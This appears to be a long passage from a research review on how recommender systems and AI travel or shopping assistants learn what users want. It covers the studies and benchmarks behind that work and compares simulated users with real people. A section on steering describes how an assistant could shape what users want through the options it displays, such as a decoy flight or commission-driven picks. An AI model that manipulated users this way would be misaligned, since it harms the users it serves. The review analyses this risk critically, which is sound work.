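| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

Suppose the system shows her one option at a time, starting with option 1. If it remembers only her latest objection, it can show her an option she has already rejected. She objects to the furniture and gets option 3, objects to the distance and gets option 7, then objects to the rent and gets option 3 again. A system that remembers all her objections goes from option 1 to option 3 to option 4.

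This still depends on her thinking of the objections. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only models that weigh about 3 kg, and never realise they could have asked for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore replace some of the best matches with *suggestions*, which are options that are not the best under the user's stated preferences but have a good chance of becoming the best if the user states one more.

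To find them, the system gives each option a score:

*score = 1 − (1 − p₁d₁) × (1 − p₂d₂) × …*

The formula has one bracket for each attribute the user hasn't mentioned. In each bracket, *p* is the chance that the user has a preference about that attribute, and *d* is the chance that such a preference would favour this option over every option that currently beats it. For option 4, the researchers set *p* at 0.5 for all three unmentioned attributes. The values of *d* are 0.5 for type of housing, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture, so the score is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.49. Option 5 scores zero because cheaper options already offer everything that might attract someone to it.

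ATA's rule of showing extremes would instead pick option 6, which is the closest to the university. The student might then think that living nearby costs 700 francs, when option 4 is five minutes away and costs 600. A rule that picks whatever differs most from option 1 would show her option 5.

### Tests on simulated and real students

Viappiani and colleagues first compared these rules on simulated users, each with nine preferences, in randomly generated catalogues. With 200 items per catalogue, their method brought out over 90% of the preferences the system was trying to discover. Choosing varied options brought out 54%, choosing extremes 22%, and choosing at random 5%. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users to state a preference whenever it would make one of the suggestions the best option. Their method is built on the same assumption, so the simulations can't show whether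 people behave that way.

They then put a search tool for real student housing online, in versions with and without suggestions, and recorded what 63 active users did. People who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to the ones they started with, while the others added 0.64. Both groups did about three rounds of searching.

To test whether people also made better choices, the researchers had 40 students use both versions under supervision. One version showed the six best matches, and the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions. About half started with each version. Afterwards, the students reviewed all 100 apartments in detail and said which they liked best. The table compares the versions using each student's first search.

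| Version used first | Found their favourite | Preferences stated | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six best matches | 45% | 5.30 | 5.60 | 8 min 9 s |
| Three best matches, three suggestions | **72%** | 5.44 | 4.05 | 7 min 39 s |

Suggestions helped more students find their favourite, in slightly less time. But each group had only about 20 students, so the 27-point gap could be due to chance. When the students switched versions, accuracy rose from 45% to 80% for those who now got suggestions, and fell from 72% to 67% for those who lost them. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 78%" is the relative increase from 45% to 80%. Practice might explain some of that increase, but the other group had just as much practice and didn't improve.

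It is less clear why the suggestions worked. They were supposed to make people state more preferences, but on the first search both groups stated almost the same number. The researchers couldn't confirm statistically that additional preferences explained the gain in accuracy, and they think the suggestions may also have led people to state better ones. Some students may simply have seen their favourite apartment among the suggestions and picked it.

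### Teaching a language model to offer possibilities

The EPFL tools could search only by attributes in a database. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open-ended conversations. In its example, someone who wants an essay with a "unique tone" can't say which tone they mean. They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realise that they want something personal but restrained.

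The researchers built a simulated user that behaves this way. A language model lists the features of a finished piece of work, such as a story, and arranges them from general to specific. For a story with a cat in it, the list might go from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". The simulated user starts out knowing only the general wishes. If it knows that it wants a pet but not yet that it wants a cat, it can't answer "What type of pet?" It discovers that it wants a cat when the assistant writes a draft with a cat in it or asks about cats directly. Several near misses, such as drafts with a dog, can together lead to the same discovery.

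Kim and colleagues used this simulated user to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A reply earned one point for each wish it helped the user discover and lost up to one point for being too long. The models learned to offer several possibilities when the user was vague, and to improve a single draft once the user's wishes were clearer.

Kim and colleagues trained versions of Llama only on creative writing, then tested them on 50 new tasks, ten of which were travel plans. The best version scored 54.6 for discovering the user's wishes. The original model scored 48.8 when instructed to help users discover what they wanted. CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, scored 45.3. However, CollabLLM was at a disadvantage because Kim and colleagues had designed their simulated users to be unable to answer general questions.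 The two sides disagree about how often real people are unable to answer such questions.

Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model plus instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained model led the original model by one person. Some participants said the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, but others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised".

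### The cost of comparing options

Showing options takes the user's time, as asking questions does. Suppose again that the three travellers in the running example are equally likely, and that each would pick their best flight from a screen showing A, B and C. Showing all three would save an average of $111 compared with booking C for everyone, while the $650 question would save $103. The screen is the better choice unless travellers would pay more than $8 to answer one question instead of comparing three flights.

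Real searches return far more than three flights. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, give a formula for how many options a system has to display for the user's favourite to be among them:

*number of options = ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^d*

Here *d* is the number of preferences the user has stated, and *ε* is the largest error in the penalties the system attaches to them. If the penalties are off by up to 20%, the system needs to show 8 options for five preferences and 58 for ten. These numbers don't depend on the size of the catalogue, which helps with flight search. But even eight itineraries would be tedious to hear from a voice assistant, and few people would read 58.

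### Steering by choice of examples

Whoever chooses the options can also influence what people end up wanting. If the screen shows flights A, B and C, people are more likely to pick C because they tend to favour a middle option. If an assistant drops A and adds a $1,400 flight, B becomes the middle option. A traveller who then picks B may believe they wanted it all along, and the assistant may record that they are willing to pay $750.

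In the supervised housing study, students chose apartments costing an average of 570 francs when they had suggestions and 532 francs when they didn't, a difference of about 7%. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction, reasoning that people would pay more only for a place that suited them better. The students' judgments after seeing the full list partly support this. But a booking site that takes a commission would also earn more if customers spent 7% more, and its customers usually won't check every alternative afterwards.

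Kim and colleagues' simulations can't measure steering, because each simulated user's possible wishes are fixed from the start and the assistant can only reveal them. The researchers acknowledge that an assistant would have more influence over people who begin with no direction. In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic raise the possibility that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

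We can't tell whether an assistant distorted a traveller's preference if the traveller had none beforehand. Slovic proposes judging the process instead. He quotes an earlier paper in which he and two colleagues said that people who design surveys of values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors help to construct their patients' preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patients. For a travel assistant, a fair process might always include the cheapest flight and choose the other examples by a rule that ignores commissions.

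### Preferences that may not last

A preference that someone forms while looking at a set of options may disappear when the display changes. Pu and Chen report that in earlier user studies, every participant changed at least one initial preference while searching for a product. Kim and colleagues, however, found a genuine reversal in only 4 of their 75 conversations. The two findings are compatible if most changes are compromises, such as raising a budget after seeing what is for sale, and few are real changes of mind.

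Both findings come from people in the middle of a task. The students in the housing study judged the apartments before living in any of them, so the study can't show whether they stayed happy with their choice after a few months there.

The EPFL papers also differ on whether an assistant should keep what it learns. Viappiani and colleagues say one advantage of example critiquing is that it produces an accurate record of preferences for future purchases. Faltings, Pu and Zhang argue that preferences about times and airlines depend on the particular trip, so the system should build a new record each time. The better policy probably depends on why the traveller rejected an option. Someone who dislikes an airport will probably still dislike it next year, but someone who turned down the 17:30 flight because of a meeting may want that flight next month.

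## Whether meeting the stated goal leaves users satisfied

Learning someone's preferences is worth the trouble only if people are often unhappy with assistants that do exactly what they ask. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that fully optimising an incomplete goal can make the user worse off, but their proof doesn't establish how often this happens to travellers. The studies in this section tested assistants on simulated travellers, or asked real people about something other than their own trips. None of them ran the most direct test, which would be to book real travellers the flights they literally asked for and ask them after the trip how satisfied they were.

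### Planning to the letter of the request

ReSHAPE, a test that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison. It gives the same planning program different specifications for the same trip and counts how often the simulated user would accept each resulting plan.

The researchers started with 102 medium and hard requests from TravelPlanner. For each request, they did the following:

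1. They added attributes that a traveller might care about, such as how often a flight runs on time.
2. They searched the available options for a trade-off, like the earlier one between restaurant ratings and meal prices.
3. They created a simulated user who would accept that trade-off but whose request rules it out.

Each simulated user has a hidden utility function that raises a plan's score when an attribute is better than the user expected and lowers it when the attribute is worse. A plan is acceptable if it respects the user's deal-breaker and scores no more than 0.05 below the best plan the request allows.

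Zhang and colleagues kept a trip only if the trade-off allowed a plan that beat the request's best plan by at least 0.05. The trade-off also had to work better than cruder changes that need no knowledge of the user, such as raising the budget. These checks left 88 trips. In another benchmark, DeepPlanning, the same procedure left 87 of the 97 shopping requests.

The planner never saw the utility function and worked from one of three specifications. The original request had three conditions: the deal-breaker, the budget and a condition that excluded the trade-off. The reference specification was the original request with the trade-off added. The empty specification kept the fixed facts of the task but none of the user's preferences. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in an acceptable plan for each of two language models used as the planner. The last row covers assistants that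 could consult the user and rewrite the specification before the planner ran.

| Specification | Travel, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Travel, GPT-6 Luna | Shopping, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Shopping, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 8 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Original request | 12 | 14 | 26 | 22 |
| Request plus one correct trade-off | **55** | **47** | 38 | **57** |
| Best rewrite by an assistant | 47 | **47** | **47** | 41 |

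In travel, one correct trade-off made the Gemini planner 4.6 times as likely to produce a plan the user would accept. Following the user's request produced an acceptable plan for 12% of trips, compared with 8% when the user's preferences were ignored, but the difference is only four trips and could be due to chance. In shopping, following the request clearly helped, raising acceptance from 9% to 26% with one planner and from 11% to 22% with the other.

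The 12% is low because many plans met the conditions and the planner couldn't tell which of them the user would like. The original request always allowed at least one acceptable plan, because the test defines "acceptable" by comparison with the best plan the request allows. Suppose 40 itineraries satisfy a traveller's conditions, and only three come close to the best one. A planner that knows only the conditions will usually pick one of the other 37. An assistant that also knew the traveller's utility function could have picked one of the three while meeting the same conditions.

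The test therefore combines the harm from following the request with the harm from knowing nothing else about the user. It also counts a trip as a failure if the planner returns no plan, which has nothing to do with preferences.

Adding the trade-off helps mainly by admitting more acceptable plans. The researchers weighted each plan by how far its utility lay from the cut-off, so borderline plans counted for little. By that measure, the original travel requests admitted less than 1% of the acceptable plans, while the reference specifications admitted 54%. But only about a quarter of the plans the reference specifications admitted were acceptable, so the planner could still easily choose a bad one.

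ReSHAPE shows how much a hidden trade-off matters when a request has one. It can't show how many real requests do, because the researchers built each simulated user around a trade-off they had already found in the options. The reference specification wouldn't help a traveller whose conditions really are strict, and might lead to a plan they hate.

The researchers checked whether people would find these trade-offs reasonable. They asked 20 participants to choose on behalf of a described traveller between a plan that met the request and one that didn't. In every scenario, most participants chose the second plan when it offered the trade-off the traveller was supposed to like. When it improved something the traveller didn't care about, most chose the plan that met the request. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time. This shows that people can apply a description of someone's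 tastes, but the participants weren't choosing their own trips.

The assistants that consulted the user had ten units of feedback and used one for each answer or reaction to a plan. With the 14 assistants in the travel test, the Gemini planner produced an acceptable plan on 10% to 47% of trips. These assistants mostly asked questions instead of showing the user plans. The weakest, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, did slightly worse than giving the planner the original request unchanged, so a conversation doesn't guarantee an improvement. In shopping, Claude Opus 4.6's rewrites did better than the reference specification with one of the planners, which is possible because the reference contains only one of the changes that could help.

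### Assistants that have to find out the rest

ReSHAPE begins with a request that states several preferences, but other tests begin with almost none, so an assistant has little to work from unless it asks or guesses well. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates travellers who name the bookings they need but not their preferences for them. Its measure is closest to correct prediction of a choice, since the assistant has to pick an option that fits all the user's preferences for that booking. A fitting option scores 1 point if it is also the best value and 0.8 otherwise, and anything else scores 0.

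The simulated traveller only hints at a preference, either when the assistant asks about the right subject or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is packed and they like to spend as little time as possible in transit. The assistant then has to infer the preference and find a flight that fits.

When Qian and colleagues tested 11 models in July 2025, the models' answers fully matched what the user wanted only about 20% of the time on average. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences by asking questions, finding 26% when it could submit one option per booking and 31% when it could submit several.

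Some scores rose sharply when assistants submitted several options for each booking and the test counted only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, even though the share of preferences that came out in its conversations fell from 27% to 15%. It learned less about the traveller but had more chances to include a good option. A real traveller might be happy with a shortlist like that, but an assistant that books without showing the options would still have to pick one.

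Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, report newer scores from a travel test in the same family: 0.57 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-4.1. They also trained two small open-weight models with a method that rewards questions whose answers change what the model does next. Both reached 0.59, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, had scored 0.28 before training. *EAU* (October 2026) reported that another trained 4-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than Gemini 3 Flash (0.606) and GPT-4.1 (0.568). These overall scores cover more than travel.

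The scores of 0.33 and almost 0.6 come from different set-ups, so the rise between them is not good evidence of a year of progress. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.17 in the original test with one option per booking and 0.28 with several. In Kong and colleagues' results, the same model scored 0.60, higher than the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The set-up must account for most of that difference. The gains from training are more convincing because the models took the same test before and after training.

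*ACCORD* covers a wider range of hidden preferences and measures how many of them the outcome meets. The strongest of its five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. That is a strict standard, because the average travel task has 11 preferences. Counting partial credit, Claude's finished travel bookings met 81% of the user's preferences on average. The score weights all preferences equally, but a real traveller's satisfaction would depend on which ones the booking missed.

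The averages also hide large differences between kinds of preference. The table shows the percentage of available credit that Claude earned for each.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Held but not mentioned | 80 | 88 |
| Flexible | 93 | 93 |
| Impossible to meet, so the user needs a fallback | 82 | 61 |
| Formed only when an option brings it to mind | 23 | 65 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because of how the travel test is marked. An assistant that misses one still earns 30% to 70% of the credit for it, so an assistant that missed them all would get about half.

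In shopping, preferences that form during the conversation were by far the hardest for every model, with scores between 9% and 30%. In travel, they were about as hard as the impossible ones. The number of options probably explains the difference. The shopping assistant searches over a million products, while the travel assistant chooses from about 14 flights or hotels, only one of which meets every preference. If the travel assistant identifies that option from the user's other preferences, it also satisfies the one the user never formed.

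A similar effect may explain how assistants did fairly well without talking to the user. DeepSeek V3.2 sent the simulated customer no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it finished, yet its purchases earned 71% of the credit for preferences the customer hadn't mentioned. Many unspoken preferences are apparently easy to guess or to satisfy by accident.

In another test on the benchmark, the models were told to consider before every step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences. This barely changed the stronger models' results, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it finished only 23% of its travel tasks, down from 96%.

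### When a designer chooses the goal

Tests with simulated travellers can't measure real satisfaction, but companies that recommend posts and videos can ask millions of users what they think. For these companies, the stated goal is the designer's metric, such as clicks or predicted ratings, which the user may not know.

McNee and colleagues argued in 2006 that accuracy is not enough to make a good recommender. For example, a hotel site could predict every guest's ratings perfectly and still recommend poorly. For a guest who will love a certain beach hotel, the most accurate list of five recommendations might be five rooms in that hotel, which would show the guest only one place to stay.

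*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for users with the tweets they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The researchers asked the users about both sets, which measured their satisfaction with individual tweets but not with the service as a whole. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

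Twitter's ranking, which was designed to get people to engage, showed them more emotionally charged tweets and more tweets hostile to their political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected to those in the chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues also examined ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This would show users less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with what they already believed. Someone who is satisfied with each tweet might still be worse informed, so satisfaction isn't a complete measure of a good outcome either.

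### Training on satisfaction itself

If clicks and watch time are poor substitutes for satisfaction, a company can try to train its system on satisfaction directly. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, does this by asking some viewers, in a question under the video, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

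The platform asks the question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click an answer on fewer than 2% of those, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. Every view, however, produces data on watching, skipping and liking. If the ranking model learned from both together, the behavioural data would far outweigh the answers.

Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own part of the model, a small set of extra weights that the behavioural data can't change. It learns from pairs of videos, one of which got a better answer than the other, by minimising

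*loss = −log σ(score of the better video − score of the other)*

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in OPEN's formula. If the better video leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so the model has a strong incentive to correct the order. A further term in the training pushes the main ranking to favour the better video too. The main ranking still decides what people see, and it still learns from their behaviour.

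The researchers tried this on 5.1% of the platform's traffic for seven days, in two parts of the service, and compared it with the existing system. They again measured satisfaction, along with behaviour.

| Change from the existing system | First part of the service | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
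| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |

This is the section's best evidence that a system can satisfy real users more by aiming at something other than behaviour. But the gains are around 1%, and watch time also rose. Li and colleagues also found that viewers watched and liked the videos they called satisfying more than their usual videos. On this platform, then, the designer's metric and viewers' satisfaction mostly agreed, and the questionnaire made only a small correction. But a metric can follow satisfaction well on average and still fail badly for one kind of content, as on Twitter, where the two diverged for political tweets.

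The questionnaire records how viewers feel partway through a video, so it misses whether they later regret the evening they spent watching. The few viewers who answer may also differ from the rest. And because the system now trains on the answers, they have become part of its stated objective, so it could favor videos that get a quick "satisfied" over ones that people would value more the next day.

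A travel site would also collect far fewer answers from each user, because many travellers book so rarely.

### How simulated users differ from people

ReSHAPE, *UserBench* and *ACCORD* all depend on simulated users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such users stand in for people, using the shopping half of τ-bench. In τ-bench, a customer with written instructions chats to a customer-service agent about matters like returning an order. A program then applies a strict test of task completion, checking whether the agent gave the right information and left the shop's database exactly as it should be.

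Even before any people took part, the measured success rate depended on which model simulated the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This roughly nine-point gap is large enough to change which of two assistants looks better.

The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks.

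The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants, about five points below its average with simulated customers on the same tasks, which was 50% by design. Within a difficulty level, however, the success rates for real and simulated customers differed by 15.1 points on average, and these differences partly cancelled out in the overall figure. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time.

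Some of this would have happened even if the simulated customers had behaved exactly like real people. With only five attempts at a task, the agent may have failed every time through bad luck, and it would probably do better on further attempts. That could explain part of the surprising success on the hardest tasks, but it can't as easily explain the drop on the moderate ones.

The simulated customers were also better stand-ins for some people than for others. The average gap between real and simulated results was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second, a difference that a test using only simulated customers would have missed.

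Conversations with simulated customers and with people failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, often because they had misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. Simulated customers were also politer, using words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people.

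*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison that included airline bookings. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%.

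The simulators gave the agent more help than people did. They tended to provide all the relevant details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they politely tried another approach, whereas people complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, so simulators won't necessarily improve as assistants do.

These findings affect the travel results in different ways. *UserBench* and *ACCORD* depend on conversation, and if their simulated travellers are more cooperative than real ones, the assistants' scores, though low, may still be too high. Both benchmarks limit this by having the simulated traveller withhold preferences, but real travellers can also be impatient or contradict themselves. ReSHAPE's comparison of the original request with the reference specification involves no conversation, so a simulated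 user's cooperativeness can't have affected it. It depends instead on whether the hidden utility functions resemble what people want, which more realistic dialogue wouldn't settle.

### What people thought of the results

A user may judge an assistant by the conversation as well as by the booking. In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people, all at graduate level, to read pairs of conversations between an agent and a simulated customer and choose the one they found more satisfying. The study therefore measured the satisfaction of people reading the conversations rather than of people using the agent.

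The researchers also scored the agents on how they worked, including whether their steps matched the request and whether what they showed the customer was relevant. In one comparison, two airline agents each completed 26% of their tasks, and readers tended to prefer the conversations of the agent with the higher average across all the criteria. In the other, two shopping agents had the same average, but one completed 36% of its tasks and the other 15%, and readers tended to prefer the agent that completed more.

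People therefore cared about both whether the agent completed the task and how it did so. The study is small, with six pairs per reader, and the agents differed in many ways the scores don't capture, such as how they wrote. The conversations also weren't entirely realistic. In 11 of 50 airline conversations Kim and colleagues checked, the simulated customer strayed from its instructions.

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the person who had talked to the agent whether it had completed the task and whether they would use it again. Participants also rated qualities such as the agent's efficiency. The researchers compared these answers with τ-bench's official result.

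Participants' judgments often differed from the benchmark's results. Participants judged that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations scored as successes, and that it had succeeded in 70.6% of those scored as failures. Their ratings of the agent's efficiency and overall performance were almost the same for both groups of conversations.

Where people and the benchmark disagreed, either could have been wrong. The official check accepts only one final state of the database, so it can reject a solution that would have suited the customer just as well. Later audits also found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks. But a customer who can't see the database may be satisfied with a booking that hasn't gone through correctly, and only discover the problem at the airport.

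A language model's rating of a conversation is not a reliable measure of user satisfaction. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, and its answers about whether it would use the agent again were much more favorable. Its answers about whether the agent had completed the task were slightly less favorable than people's. Travel benchmarks that use a language model to grade conversations, such as Cheng and colleagues', may therefore overstate how much people would enjoy those conversations.

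Zhou and colleagues' study comes closer than the others to addressing whether bookings that follow the literal request satisfy travellers, because it has real people, airline bookings and the participants' own ratings. But the participants were playing assigned roles. In one task, they had to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle using a list of what the customer wanted. Their own flight preferences did not affect whether the agent succeeded, and they never had to take the flight. If the instructions didn't mention arrival times, a participant could reasonably rate a booking that landed at 3 a.m. as a complete success.

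## How much users differ, and whether a good default is enough

A *default* is what an assistant assumes about someone it knows nothing about. For example, it can avoid booking flights that land at 3 a.m., because most people would rather not take them. If most people wanted nearly the same things, a sensible default would remove most of the need to personalise.

Some evidence suggests that a good default can be enough. Zijlstra and Faber (2024) report in *Non-stop flying* that 84% of passengers who start or end their trip in the Netherlands and use Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fly non-stop. Another 6% connect even though a non-stop flight exists, and 10% have no non-stop option. So about 93% of passengers who could fly non-stop did. An assistant that always booked a non-stop flight when one was available would seldom be wrong, though this is partly because people choose destinations and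 dates that have non-stop flights.

But people who agree on what is better can still disagree on how much it matters. The three travellers in the running example all prefer lower fares, shorter trips and fewer stops, yet each needs a different flight. A default can easily include these shared preferences, but it is harder to determine how much their strength varies between users.

### How researchers measure differences between travellers

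Transport researchers usually fit weights for price and travel time to people's choices between hypothetical flights, as in a conjoint survey. The simplest model gives everyone the same weights, and dividing the time weight by the price weight gives the *willingness to pay* for an hour saved. This ratio can be high either because the traveller hates long journeys or because they don't care much about money.

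A *latent-class model* allows for several groups of travellers, each with its own weights. The researcher doesn't know who belongs to which group, so the model considers every possibility. With two groups,

*P(a person's choices) = share in group 1 × P(those choices with group 1's weights) + share in group 2 × P(those choices with group 2's weights)*

The software searches for the shares and weights that make people's actual choices most likely. It can also estimate how a person's income or reason for travelling affects their chance of being in each group.

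A *mixed-logit model* assumes that weights vary smoothly across the population rather than by group. The weights often follow a bell curve, and the model estimates its centre and width. This allows for more variety, but Hess (2007), in *Posterior analysis of random taste coefficients in air travel behaviour modelling*, warns that it makes willingness to pay hard to calculate. One reason is that some travellers' price weights may be close to zero. Someone with a time weight of 1.6 and a price weight of 0.02 would pay $80 to save an hour, but with a price weight of 0.001 they would pay $1,600.

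Warburg, Bhat and Adler (2006) used a mixed-logit model to check whether personal details explain the differences. Gender and income had the most noticeable effects, but willingness to pay still varied substantially among business passengers who matched on every recorded detail. A default based on such details would therefore miss part of the variation.

### What travellers would pay

*Measuring Air Carrier Passengers Values of Time by Trip Component* (Landau, Gosling and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,171 travellers in the United States. *The Importance of Direct Routes for Air Travel Itinerary Choices* (Moleman, Kroesen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,211 Dutch travellers, who each made nine choices among three flights to New York or Singapore. The table also includes Zijlstra and Faber's estimates for avoiding a transfer.

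| Survey | Travellers | An hour saved | Avoiding a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau and colleagues | Leisure | $35 | – |
| | Business | $51 | – |
| Moleman and colleagues | Price-sensitive (68%) | €71 | €28 |
| | Time-sensitive (32%) | €201 | €306 |
| Zijlstra and Faber | Non-business | – | €115 |
| | Business | – | €220 |

The two sets of transfer figures aren't directly comparable. Zijlstra and Faber's figures cover a typical transfer of about an hour, while Moleman and colleagues estimate the value of a direct flight separately from the time it saves.

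In the American survey, income mattered more than the reason for the trip. Leisure travellers earning under $75,000 would pay $30 to save an hour of flight time, and those earning $200,000 or more would pay $95. For business travellers, the figures were $34 and $101. The higher-earning leisure travellers therefore valued an hour almost three times as highly as the lower-earning business travellers.

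Moleman and colleagues' two groups differ mainly in how sensitive they are to price. Their time weights are almost the same (−0.34 for the price-sensitive group and −0.32 for the time-sensitive one), but the price-sensitive group's price weight is three times as large. If both groups choose equally consistently, they dislike an extra hour about equally and differ in how much they mind paying to avoid it. Zijlstra and Faber likewise find that business travellers don't dislike transfers more than other people do. Business travellers are less sensitive to price, often because an employer or client is paying, so they pay more to avoid transfers.

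Asking who is paying doesn't reliably show whether a traveller is time-sensitive, though it might seem more useful than asking about layovers. Among the Dutch travellers whose employers paid the whole fare, only 42% were in the time-sensitive group, compared with 21% of those who got no compensation.

The reason for a trip doesn't reliably show whether a traveller is time-sensitive or price-sensitive either. In this survey, 63% of business travellers and 21% of other travellers were time-sensitive. An assistant that treated everyone as price-sensitive would be wrong about 32% of respondents. Treating business travellers as time-sensitive and everyone else as price-sensitive would only reduce that to 25%.

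These figures have some weaknesses. The Dutch sample was 90% male, and neither group's estimate for a direct flight was statistically significant at the 5% level. Moleman and colleagues also note that such surveys commonly overstate willingness to pay. On the other hand, two groups may be too few. Models with three and four groups fitted the choices better, but the researchers kept the two-group model because it was easier to interpret.

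### Preferred departure times

Putting a price on a preferred departure time is harder because travellers don't agree on which times are better. Someone with a morning meeting may want an earlier flight than someone who has to take children to school first. In *Incorporating continuous representation of preferences for flight departure times*, Wen, Huang and Fu (2020) handled this with trigonometric functions in a study of flights between Taiwan and China. These functions can repeat every 24 hours, so a model can treat 11:50 p.m. and 12:10 a.m. as close together and let the preferred time fall anywhere in the day.

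The Dutch survey indirectly measures how much travelers value a convenient flight time, since more flights a day make one easier to find. The price-sensitive group would pay about €12 for each additional daily flight. Surprisingly, the time-sensitive group showed no clear preference for more flights.

Travellers' actual choices suggest that timing can matter more than a strong dislike of transfers. Zijlstra and Faber report that on trips of up to about 3,000 km, 22% of business travellers took a connecting flight when they could have flown non-stop, compared with 8% of other travellers. Business travellers would pay more to avoid a transfer, but they have less freedom to change their schedule. If a destination 3,000 km away has only one non-stop flight a week, more than half of business travellers will connect. A default of "non-stop for business trips" would be wrong for many of these trips.

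### The same person on another trip

All these estimates describe a person on a particular kind of trip, and the same person may budget differently for work and holidays. Zijlstra and Faber found that willingness to pay to avoid a transfer also depends on whether the trip is urgent (booked less than a week ahead) and on what the traveller could do instead. Someone who could choose another destination, take a train or stay at home has less reason to accept a transfer.

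In Moleman and colleagues' survey, more than 80% of people who travelled with others adapted their choice of flight to the others' preferences. An assistant that knew one traveller's preferences perfectly could still book a flight that suited nobody else in the group.

Weights may also change with experience. People who had often made transfers were much more likely to be in the price-sensitive group, perhaps because they had learned that transfers aren't so bad. But they may have made more transfers because they minded them less to begin with. The surveys can't separate these explanations because they compare different people and kinds of trip instead of following the same person over time.

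### Five hundred people choose flights

A default should work best when people's tastes are predictable. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to learn from simulated travellers' choices, and also tested the models on 500 real people. Each person rated their preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price on five-point scales, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds, with at least 30 seconds to think each time. The researchers told participants to choose consistently with their stated preferences.

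With real users, models without the extra training did well from the start, even though they had done poorly with simulated users. This seems to be mainly because the simulated users were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones, while most real people said they preferred cheap ones. When the researchers limited the simulated users to sets of preferences that real participants had stated, the accuracy of the Gemma model without the extra training rose from 37% to about 60%, because its existing assumptions fitted these users better.

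However, only the trained models improved as they saw more of a person's choices. Models trained on the ideal assistant's guesses beat those trained on correct answers. They also beat the untrained models, though not in every model family.

People's inconsistency limited how well any assistant could do. They chose the flight their stated preferences favoured only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. About 40% of participants did so in at least four of the five rounds. All the models were more accurate for these people, and training gave Gemma a larger advantage.

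The researchers also had the models predict the choices people would have made if they had followed their stated preferences exactly, which removed the inconsistency. The untrained Gemma was the most accurate before it had seen any choices, but it got worse as it saw more. The version trained on the ideal assistant's guesses ended up the most accurate. This suggests that learning about the individual can beat a good default when people's choices reflect stable preferences, although the test used calculated choices rather than real ones.

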